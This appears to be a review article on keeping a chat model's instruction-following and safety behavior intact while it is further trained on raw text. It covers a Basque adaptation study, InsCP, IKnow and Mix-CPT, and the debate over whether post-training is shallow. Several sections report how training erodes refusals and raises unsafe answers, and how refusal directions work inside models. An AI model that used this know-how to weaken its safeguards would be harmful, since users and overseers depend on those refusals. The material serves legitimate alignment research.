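Raw text such as ordinary news doesn't teach a model to behave badly, so it may not leave hidden triggers of this kind. But a chat model trained on company documents could plausibly recover in everyday conversation after retraining and still be unreliable when a user pastes in a similar document. A team can check for this by adding passages from those documents to the prompts in its instruction-following and refusal tests.

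The retraining examples also have to cover every behavior the team wants back. Retraining only on helpful answers could raise an eroded model's IFEval score but leave its refusals weak. Similarly, ordinary instruction tuning left Sarasua and colleagues' Basque-trained base model unsafe in English.

Retraining on only English examples might also fail to fix problems in other languages. Li and Lee's training, for example, made Llama 2 more toxic mainly in Chinese. In some languages, even fully restoring the original behavior may not be enough, since the original Llama 3.1 chat model already failed most of the Basque safety test.

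## Can the behavior be kept while the new text is learned?

A chat model can learn from raw text and keep much of its behavior if the training also includes example dialogues. The best evidence comes from a study of Basque by Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025). *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* found that a chat model was a better starting point than a base model. This at first seems to contradict the Samsung experiment by Jindal and colleagues, whose news results suggest leaving the chat model alone and using the chat vector, the approach that *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead* promotes.

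### Eighteen ways to make a Basque chatbot

Sainz and colleagues, at the University of the Basque Country, started from three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights: the base model, the chat model, and a base model that they had already trained on Basque. They trained these on combinations of three kinds of data:

- 3.5 billion tokens of raw Basque text, such as news, Wikipedia and web pages
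- a million English instructions with replies (350 million tokens)
- Basque translations of those instructions (503 million tokens)

This gives 3 × 2³, or 24, combinations. Without the redundant ones, the team had 18 models, including the unchanged chat model.

The English instructions came from the chat model itself. The researchers gave it a chat template that ended just after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model wrote a user's request and then answered it. This method, called Magpie, produces examples of a chat model's behavior without the developer's private post-training data. The Basque-trained base model then translated the examples, occasionally making mistakes. For instance, it turned a request to translate a sentence into English into a request to translate it into Basque.

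The team tested the models on 27 benchmarks, of which 14 were in Basque, nine in English and four in Spanish. It also ran a public "arena" for two weeks, in which 1,680 Basque speakers wrote prompts, compared replies from two unnamed models and recorded 12,890 preferences. The arena score comes from a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(model i beats model j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

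score = 1000 + 400 · θ

By this formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win 56% of its comparisons. Under the usual convention for Elo ratings, which the paper says its scores resemble, it would win 64%.

The table shows the main results. "English math" refers to MGSM, a set of grade-school problems for which the model has to write out a solution.

| Starting model | Training data | Basque tests (%) | Arena score | English math (%) |
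|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 51.8 | 722 | 87.2 |
| Chat | Basque text | 62.7 | 942 | 68.4 |
| Chat | Basque text, English instructions | 64.2 | 1038 | 81.2 |
| Chat | Basque text, Basque instructions | 63.7 | 1050 | 72.0 |
| Chat | Basque text, both | 64.2 | 1050 | 84.8 |
| Base | Basque text, English instructions | 60.9 | 1017 | 79.2 |
| Base | Basque text, Basque instructions | 59.0 | 985 | 62.0 |
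| Base | Basque text, both | 61.2 | 1025 | 74.4 |
| Basque-trained base | Both kinds of instructions | 61.0 | 1008 | 73.2 |

With the same training data, models that started from the chat model always did better than those that started from the base model. The advantage in the arena was modest, though. With both kinds of instructions it was 25 points, which means winning 52 to 54% of comparisons. Teaching the base model Basque first and instruction-following second worked about as well as teaching it both at once.

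### The chat model that saw only raw text

The second row of the table matters most here because that model had no instructions in its training mix. Its English math score fell from 87.2% to 68.4%. The original base model scored 55.2%, so the chat model lost (87.2 − 68.4) / (87.2 − 55.2), or 59%, of its gain over the base model. The base model trained on Basque also scored 55.2%, so using it as the baseline gives the same result.

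Mixing in English and Basque instructions prevented most of this loss. With both, the share lost was 7.5%, a difference of six problems out of 250, which could be chance. With English alone it was 19%, and with Basque alone it was 48%. So the instructions mainly protected the language they were written in. They also partly protected Spanish, which none of the added data covered. The Spanish math score fell from 78.8% to 61.2% with raw text alone, but only to 72.8% with both kinds of instructions.

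Training on the instructions lowered scores on some English tests. On one that asks for the right ending to a short story, the chat model scored 83.5% originally, 83.3% after training on raw Basque, and 74.1% after training on Basque with both kinds of instructions. A chat model trained on the instructions alone scored even lower, at 69.5%, so the Basque text didn't cause the drop. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to plain-text endings, and training on so many dialogues may have made it worse at predicting plain text.

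In the arena, training on raw text alone raised the chat model's score by 220 points, because the original model wrote such poor Basque. Including instructions in the training mix raised it by up to another 108 points. The raw-text model fell further behind on content than on the quality of its Basque, as we'd expect if it had learned the language but become worse at answering.

### Do the two studies really disagree?

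Jindal and colleagues compared a chat model trained on raw text with a base model that received the same text and then the chat vector. Sainz and colleagues compared chat and base models that had both received instructions, but the two studies agree where they overlap. After training on raw text alone, the Basque model lost 59% of its gain in English math, and the Samsung model lost about half of its gain on IFEval.

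The Samsung result looks like a failure and the Basque result like a success because the new text was in different languages. Llama could already read English news, so the Samsung tests had little new ability to measure. The chat model trained on Basque text learned a language in which it had been close to useless, and Basque speakers preferred the resulting model even though it had lost some of its skills.

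The choice of test matters just as much. The chat model trained on raw text came fourth of the 18 models on the Basque benchmarks, which were nearly all multiple choice, but thirteenth in the arena. Nine of the models were base models further trained on both Basque text and instructions. The raw-text chat model beat all nine on the benchmarks and lost to all nine in the arena. A team using only the benchmarks would conclude that a chat model can safely be trained on raw text, but the arena results favor starting from the base model.

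So a chat model is the better starting point if the mix includes instructions. Results from the company assistant built by Thinking Machines support this, since adding chat data to the mix prevented most of its drop on IFEval, an instruction-following test that the Basque study did not use. The added chat data did make the assistant learn less about the company, whereas adding instructions slightly raised the Basque model's scores on Basque tests.

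The instruction dataset may not need to be large. In a pilot test, increasing it from one million to four million instructions raised the average benchmark score only from 61.4% to 62.0%, and the researchers thought the replies were worse.

Larger models may also keep more of their original behavior. When Sainz and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight chat model on Basque text and English instructions, its English math score stayed at 94.8%. The same recipe lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score by six points. The larger model's arena score of 1141 was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (1153) but further below GPT-4o's (1188).

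### Unsafe answers and false refusals

Sainz and colleagues also tested safety, on a very small scale. They wrote 50 prompts in Basque and English, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful, and three people judged the replies. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 prompts of each kind. They also ran BBQ, a much larger test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes. All the adapted models in the table were trained on Basque text and English instructions.

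| Model | Unsafe answers, Basque (%) | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Bias test, Basque (%) | Bias test, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B chat, original | 8 | 4 | 71.0 | 87.7 |
| 8B chat, adapted | 24 | 16 | 70.8 | 87.1 |
| 8B base, adapted | 44 | 20 | 51.7 | 72.4 |
| 70B chat, original | 20 | 8 | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| 70B chat, adapted | 4 | 4 | 85.3 | 94.4 |

False refusals were almost absent. The adapted base model wrongly declined one harmless English prompt, and no other model declined any.

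The paper concludes that much of the chat model's safety and bias training carried over. The bias scores support this well: they hardly changed in the adapted chat models and were far lower in the adapted base model. The refusal results are less reassuring. In English, the smaller chat model went from one unsafe answer to four, while the model that never had the official safety training gave five. In Basque it went from two to six, though the paper attributes the original model's low count to confused replies that happened to be harmless. The larger model gave fewer unsafe answers after adaptation. The test used only 25 prompts, so none of these changes means much.

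The Basque study didn't include the safety test for the chat model trained only on raw Basque, so it can't show how many refusals raw text removes or how many the instructions preserved. The instructions covered general requests, code, math, arithmetic and translation, but not safety. Safety examples would be easy to add by having the original chat model answer harmful requests and including its refusals in the training data. Alssum and colleagues needed only 250 stored safety examples to protect refusals during fine-tuning.

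### Putting the text inside the chat template

Mixing in dialogues leaves the raw text unchanged, but two other methods reformat it to more closely resemble the model's post-training data. The table shows the invented sentence about the harbor bridge in each format.

| Format | In the user's turn | In the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raw text | No turns; the sentence stands alone | – |
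| InsCP | Nothing | The harbor bridge reopened on Tuesday after two years of repairs. |
| IKnow, masked token | Complete the masked token: The harbor bridge ____ on Tuesday after two years of repairs. | reopened |
| IKnow, masked phrase | Complete the masked words: The harbor bridge reopened on Tuesday after ____. | two years of repairs |
| IKnow, text to facts | Please extract knowledge tuples (subject, verb, object) from the text: (the sentence) | (harbor bridge, reopened, Tuesday) |
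| IKnow, facts to text | The same task in reverse | The sentence |

InsCP (instruction continual pre-training) is the simpler method. In *InstructionCP*, Chen and Lee (2024) put each piece of text in Llama 3's chat template as the assistant's reply and left the user's turn empty. They used the ordinary pretraining loss. They trained the 8-billion-parameter chat model for ten passes over 100 million tokens of Traditional Chinese, then trained another copy on the same text without the template.

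| Measure | Original chat model | Trained without the template | Trained with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese (%) | 9 | 49 | 99 |
| Conversation, English (0–10) | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Conversation, Chinese (0–10) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Toxicity score, English | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity score, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MMLU, English exam (%) | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
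| Questions about Taiwan (%) | 23.3 | 41.3 | 48.5 |

The conversation scores come from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. Without the template, the English score fell from 7.8 to 4.3, but with it the score hardly changed. The template also helped a Japanese version trained on 70 million tokens, which scored 6.6 with it and 4.8 without it, compared with 4.9 for the original model.

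Some of the apparent gain in Chinese and Japanese comes only from answering in the right language, because Chen and Lee told GPT-4 to give zero to any answer in the wrong language. The English result is better evidence that the template protects chat behavior. They noticed that the model trained without the template added irrelevant text and seemed to have lost the ability to end a conversation. The template may help simply because it puts an end-of-turn marker after every piece of text, which keeps training the model to stop. A useful control would be to train on plain text with only the end marker added.

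It's harder to accept InsCP as a method for raw text, because the training data wasn't ordinary raw text. It consisted of instructions and replies, which Chen and Lee had split into separate pieces. They also tried Wikipedia text and found that the method needed instruction data with low *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. All the instruction data below that level worked, while the Wikipedia text was above 30. Low-perplexity text probably resembles what the model would have written anyway, so training on it changes the model little. A news archive or a manual full of unfamiliar terms would be a harder test.

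The safety evidence is also thin. Chen and Lee report that the model kept the effects of its reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on toxicity, truthfulness and sentiment, but they don't base this on refusals. They also don't say whether the toxicity scores are fractions or percentages. If they are percentages, all three models were almost never toxic and the differences hardly matter.

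### Turning the text into tasks

*IKnow* goes further than InsCP by turning each sentence of raw text into a small exercise. Software that analyzes grammar finds the phrases in the sentence and identifies who did what to whom. A simple program then uses these to build the requests and replies in the table. As in ordinary fine-tuning, only the reply counts toward the loss. The method needs no base weights, no existing instruction data and no stronger model to write examples.

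Its developers, Zhang, Mai and Flek, imagined a company assistant that can read a new manual before employees ask about it. They trained two small chat models on the documents behind a set of test questions and then asked the models those questions. The table gives the results for news articles, scored from 0 to 100 by the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Chat model | Weights trained | Before training | Ordinary next-token training | Masked token | Masked phrase | Facts |
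|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | All | 34.7 | 0.2 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LoRA | 34.7 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | All | 28.7 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | LoRA | 28.7 | 29.3 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 29.5 |

The exercises did better than ordinary training in 19 of 24 comparisons, counting those on a second set of questions about scientific papers. The five comparisons in which they did worse all used Llama trained with LoRA. Most of the differences were only a point or two, and each result comes from a single run.

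The complete collapse to a score of 0.2 probably has more to do with the training settings than with the format of the text. When the team trained LoRA adapters instead, using the same raw text and the same next-token loss, the score rose to 37.2.

The chat format doesn't guarantee protection either. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method, called ISCA, on the same Llama model. After the masked-token exercise, the model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 76.5% to 40.4%. After the masked-phrase exercise, it was 76.6%. Answers on SQuAD must match exactly, and many are several words long. The model still responded to requests, but after practising single-token replies, it may well have given answers that were too short.

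Neither version of the work reports results for IFEval, refusals or false refusals. Better answers about the documents show that the model remained usable for that purpose, but they don't show whether it would still keep to a word limit or refuse to help with a crime.

Other projects use more varied exercises, which are more expensive to produce. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) uses a separate model to write questions and answers about each text, attaches them to the text and trains on every token. *DACIP-RC* (2025) does something similar with transcripts of business conversations. It uses 41 handwritten prompts to generate more than 25 million training examples, and training on these made smaller models better at business tasks they hadn't been trained on. These exercises resemble users' requests more than fill-in-the-blank exercises do, so they may do more to preserve general instruction-following,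 but they require a capable model to write them.

### Using the old model's predictions as a restraint

Another approach keeps the training text unchanged and limits how much the model can change. Li and Lee tried crude versions of this, frozen layers and adapters, which protected the model mostly by keeping it from learning. *SCALE* (2026), which enlarges the model, reports less forgetting on English tests during training on Korean text.

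*Self-distillation* constrains the model's predictions instead of its weights. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the loss penalizes the model being trained for predicting differently. This penalty can also hinder learning, since a model whose predictions always matched the original's would learn nothing from the new text.

*Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by editing the original model's predictions before using them as training targets. Suppose that after "The harbor bridge reopened on", the original model gives "Monday" a probability of 60%, "Tuesday" 25%, "Friday" 10% and everything else 5%, but the next word in the new text is "Tuesday". The method swaps the scores of the correct token and the most likely token, so the target becomes 60% for "Tuesday" and 25% for "Monday", with the other probabilities unchanged. If the correct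 token was already the most likely, the method leaves the predictions as they are.

The full loss combines ordinary next-token training with a penalty for departing from this target:

L = α · L_next + (1 − α) · L_distill

L_distill = Σⱼ Σᵥ pⱼ(v) log( pⱼ(v) / qⱼ(v) )

Here pⱼ(v) is the new model's probability for token v at position j, and qⱼ(v) is the edited prediction of the original. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would reward disagreement and must be a misprint.)

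Jiang and colleagues set α to 0.8, which makes the restraint quite light. In the bridge example, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of about 99%, compared with 100% in ordinary training. The restraint also applies only to the text the model is training on. If that text were all news, the restraint would limit changes to the model's predictions about news, but nothing would directly protect its replies to users.

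Mix-CPT therefore mixes raw text about one subject with dialogues, which consist of about 390,000 general instructions and preferred replies with the chat template removed. The table shows how training on one subject affected skills in another.

| Base model | New text | Test | Before (%) | Raw text alone (%) | With dialogues (%) | With dialogues and distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
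| Llama 3 8B | Math | Code | 42.3 | 29.0 | 42.4 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Code | English exams | 51.0 | 51.1 | 46.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | Wikipedia | Code | 60.0 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | Code | English exams | 46.6 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 48.2 |

The dialogues prevented most of the damage to coding, and distillation added a few points. The dialogues lowered Llama's exam scores, and distillation restored them. Jiang and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the weights, but this preserved general skills less well than distillation did. Alssum and colleagues found much the same with refusals.

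Mix-CPT can't show whether self-distillation preserves chat behavior, because every experiment started from a base model. Chat training came afterward, with 10,000 instructions and 10,000 preference pairs. The resulting Llama models scored between 68.9 and 72.1 on MT-Bench (scores multiplied by ten), compared with 66.5 to 70.9 for models trained in the usual order, on raw text and then with full chat training. None of these models came close to Meta's own chat model, which scored 80.4, and that is a good argument for preserving official post-training where possible.

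Padmanabhan and colleagues applied a kind of distillation to chat models and concluded that the models kept the abilities gained in post-training, but they used only small sets of news.

### What each method requires

A team that has only a chat model can use any of these methods except the chat vector. The methods differ more in the data they need and how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | Instruction data | Base weights | Extra computation | Evidence on chat behavior |
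|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in dialogues | Needed, but the chat model can write it | Not needed | 12 to 35% more training time in the Basque study, plus the writing | People's preferences and English math; 50 safety prompts |
| InsCP | Needed so far | Not needed | Almost none | GPT-4's grades; toxicity but no refusals |
| IKnow | Not needed | Not needed | Grammatical analysis of the text | Question answering only, in models with up to 3 billion weights |
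| Self-distillation | Used in Mix-CPT | Not needed | About a third more | None in Mix-CPT, which starts from base models |
| Chat vector | Not needed | Needed | Almost none | IFEval, people's grades and several safety tests |

The figure for self-distillation is a rough estimate. A training step takes about three times as much computation as reading the text, and the frozen copy has to read everything once. The copy also takes up memory. Jiang and colleagues halved the extra computation by applying the penalty to a random half of the data. After training on medical text, Llama averaged 47.4% on four general tests this way, compared with 47.6% for the full method and 43.7% for ordinary training.

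The methods can be combined because they change different things: the mix of data, its format and the loss. For a team without the base weights, the best-supported choice is to include dialogues written by the chat model itself, including refusals. A team with the base weights can't yet tell whether this would work better than a chat vector. None of the 18 Basque models used a chat vector, although Sainz and colleagues had the three sets of weights needed to make such a model without further training.

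## What does this show about how deep post-training goes?

Further training easily disturbs chat behavior, and a little more training often brings it back. It is tempting to conclude that post-training is shallow, but in this literature "shallow" has at least four meanings:

- Post-training adds little new knowledge or ability.
- It changes the weights only slightly, or only in a simple way.
- Later training easily removes its effects.
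- A short round of retraining easily restores them.

One of these can be true without the others. Somebody who memorizes a phone number has learned something new, but may forget it within the hour, and practising other phone numbers won't bring it back. Similarly, Sheikh's model learned to multiply in base 7, which its base model could hardly do, then lost the skill after a short round of instruction tuning. Refusals, by contrast, return after very little retraining, but that may be because almost any model learns to refuse quickly.

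### Small changes to the weights

A large change in behavior can come from a small change in the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimization. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not measurably changed.

Few weights changed, but they were scattered through nearly every matrix. In the four models whose updates the researchers analyzed this way, the change to a matrix had, on average, more than 99% of the highest possible *rank*, which is the number of independent directions in it. A small LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes, so it could not reproduce these exactly.

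Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. By this measure, it changes a model more deeply than reinforcement learning does, even if the example dialogues teach only a polite format. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited training to an adapter with 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes). They added it to the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and trained it on grade-school math problems with reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%.

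Twenty-six bytes can hold very little mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Some of the gain may not be mathematical. The paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model in a different test setup, so the adapter may partly have learned what the first setup required. The gain was still substantial on a broader set of six math tests, where training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1% and training every weight raised it to 55.2%.

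### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that post-training adds little. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* was that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. The model could also hold a conversation, although none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation.

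The model did less well on safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to turn down a request. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had the Llama 2 7B chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the replies, given the text before it. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were often stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

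These percentages can be misleading, because the base model was always given the chat model's reply up to the token being compared. Once a reply has begun "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can continue it quite well. The few tokens on which the models differ may determine what the whole reply is about, as when a refusal depends on its opening words.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get chat behavior from base models without training them further. Their prompt, URIAL, contains a description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded safety on the same scale.

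| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain question | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Official chat model | 4.10 | 5.00 |

The prompted base model was about as helpful as the chat model, and with eight examples it was nearly as safe. For Mistral 7B, the prompted base model scored higher than the official chat version on every graded quality. Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still need training.

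### Where the hypothesis falls short

The prompt worked much worse on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, each with a question and a follow-up, scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average, base model with URIAL | Average, official chat model | Follow-up, base model with URIAL | Follow-up, official chat model |
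|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, scored nearly as well as their chat versions. The other three did not, and they did especially badly on the follow-up questions. One possible reason for the gap is better post-training. But with the same prompt, Llama 3 70B scored lower than the older Llama 2 70B, which suggests that the prompt failed to bring out abilities the newer base model had.

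URIAL's three examples also contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the chat model's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Prompting can produce much of a chat model's behavior, but it didn't produce all of it in these experiments.

Preferences can also be misleading evidence. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of a set of math problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies to those problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. Because it so strongly preferred the copy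 that solved fewer problems, GPT-4o was probably judging style.

They also counted what kinds of mistakes remained after fine-tuning on more data. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. This held for math, code, multistep questions and, less regularly, IFEval. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

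A defender could reply that the extra examples only make the model use existing skills more reliably. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting as superficial only what the model can learn by adjusting its output layer. This adjustment reproduced the chat model's safety and low toxicity, but not its performance on math or TruthfulQA. So post-training may be superficial for refusals and less so for reasoning, although a model can have an ability that adjusting its output layer doesn't bring out.

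### Measuring how little a model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what the hypothesis means. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's weights θ and must reach a score of at least δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

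The program P might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small adapter. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Success with a clever prompt, few examples or few trained weights is evidence for this, and the lengths of all three can be compared in bits.

Some of the programs were short. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the Olmo 3 32B pretrained model's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

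Reaching the highest scores took larger programs. The Olmo 3 7B base model's best IFEval score was 68.5%, with a program of about 3 megabytes. After post-training, the model needed almost no program to perform well, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte had little effect.

Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the best IFEval score was 49.6% before post-training and 70.5% after. Post-training may have added new ability, or there may be a better program for the base model that nobody has found. The search can only put an upper limit on the program length needed. The post-training data for both models also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which gave the post-trained versions an advantage on these tests.

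With a long enough program, even a randomly initialized Olmo network passed 26.6% of IFEval. Some of the test's instructions evidently require very little understanding, which matters for any study that relies on it.

This definition measures how little training or prompting it takes to *add* a behavior. It doesn't predict how quickly other training would remove it. It does give another reason for caution about fast recoveries, because if a few hundred bytes can bring out a skill in a base model, a few examples could do the same in an eroded chat model, even if nothing from its post-training had survived.

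### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The 1,000-example argument was about supervised fine-tuning, but much of today's post-training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers often study it with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

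A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare solutions more common, it should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little.

Many experiments have found this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model could already produce the solutions found by models trained with reinforcement learning, and that training often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

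In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which tokens accounted for the gain from reinforcement learning. The training had raised the score of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

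The important choices were few, but the training still taught the model which tokens to choose. Accuracy reached 18.4% with the trained model's tokens, compared with only 14.7% when the researchers used the base model's first choice at the same positions. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit either. The method used the trained model at every step to identify the right tokens.

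Other work finds new abilities after post-training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address a weakness in the usual method, which compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The researchers added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning.

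Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models and three math tests, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. Four of the five models already had post-training, so the paper's "base model" often means the model before this experiment. The result still shows that later training can increase the number of problems a model can solve, at least within 256 attempts.

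*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that even reinforcement learning without a teacher can do this, by making small steps so reliable that the model can chain them into solutions it never produced before. If each of 20 steps succeeds 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, but at 98% per step it succeeds about two times in three. Whether such a chain is a new ability or an old one made reliable is partly a matter of definition.

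### Chat behavior in base models

Base models sometimes behave like chat models before any post-training, most clearly when they refuse harmful requests. Interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, while their chat versions refused 90%.

Newer base models might have learned to refuse from chatbot output on the web, or from the synthetic text and instruction data that developers include in pretraining, as Alibaba did for Qwen2. But LLaMA 1, whose training text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes it just claimed not to understand, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

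The researchers also compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a "refusal direction", and adding it to a model's activity makes the model refuse more. In Qwen and Gemma, a direction taken from the chat model also worked in the base model, so post-training had probably strengthened a mechanism that already existed. The match was much poorer in LLaMA 1, where post-training may have built more of the mechanism. It's hard to be sure that the date of the training text was the reason, because the researchers tested only one such model, and it was rather weak.

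A similar method can turn a base model into an assistant. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, an informal online report, describes an experiment with the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model. The experimenter froze its weights and trained only a *steering vector* for each layer, a list of numbers added to the layer's activity whatever the prompt. The simplest version had 92,000 numbers in total. The resulting model followed instructions, called itself an AI assistant and came close to the official chat model on 25 test conversations.

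It had the most trouble ending its turn. After six to eight exchanges, one of the better versions would start writing the user's next message too. The chat model that Chen and Lee trained on text without a template had much the same problem, so stopping at the right moment may depend more on post-training than politeness does.

The title is too strong, however. The vectors were trained on example dialogues with the same kind of training as supervised fine-tuning, so this was a very small amount of post-training. Qwen3's pretraining data may also have included many dialogues. It would be more surprising if the method worked on a model trained only on old books.

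Base and chat models also seem to represent text in much the same way. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers trained one on the base version of Mistral 7B and found that it described the chat version's activity nearly as well as one trained on the chat version. The same was true of a small Qwen model but not of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

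Most of that comparison used ordinary text, on which we'd expect the two versions to behave alike, and it left out a small number of extreme values. Models with the same features can also behave differently, and post-training might mainly change how a model combines them.

### Turning post-training down

If a chat model is a base model plus a chat vector, it should be possible to add only a fraction of that vector. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, using a method called *partial adaptation*. Across several model families, the partially adapted models were better than the full chat models at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, but somewhat worse at following instructions on AlpacaEval, where a strong model judges the replies.

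Post-training therefore seems to suppress some useful behaviors of the base model. If continued pretraining simply moved a chat model back toward its base model, it should restore those behaviors. Padmanabhan and colleagues did see Qwen3 improve on difficult reasoning tasks, which fits this explanation. But in the Samsung experiment, training on news made both the chat model and the base model worse at copying an answer format from examples, so training on raw text must do some damage besides undoing post-training.

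### Does erosion prove that post-training was shallow?

Forgetting alone can't prove that post-training is shallow. The tiny networks in which researchers first noticed catastrophic forgetting had no post-training, and they still lost what they had learned. We could conclude that chat behavior is especially shallow only if the same further training removed it faster than it removed knowledge the model had learned equally well.

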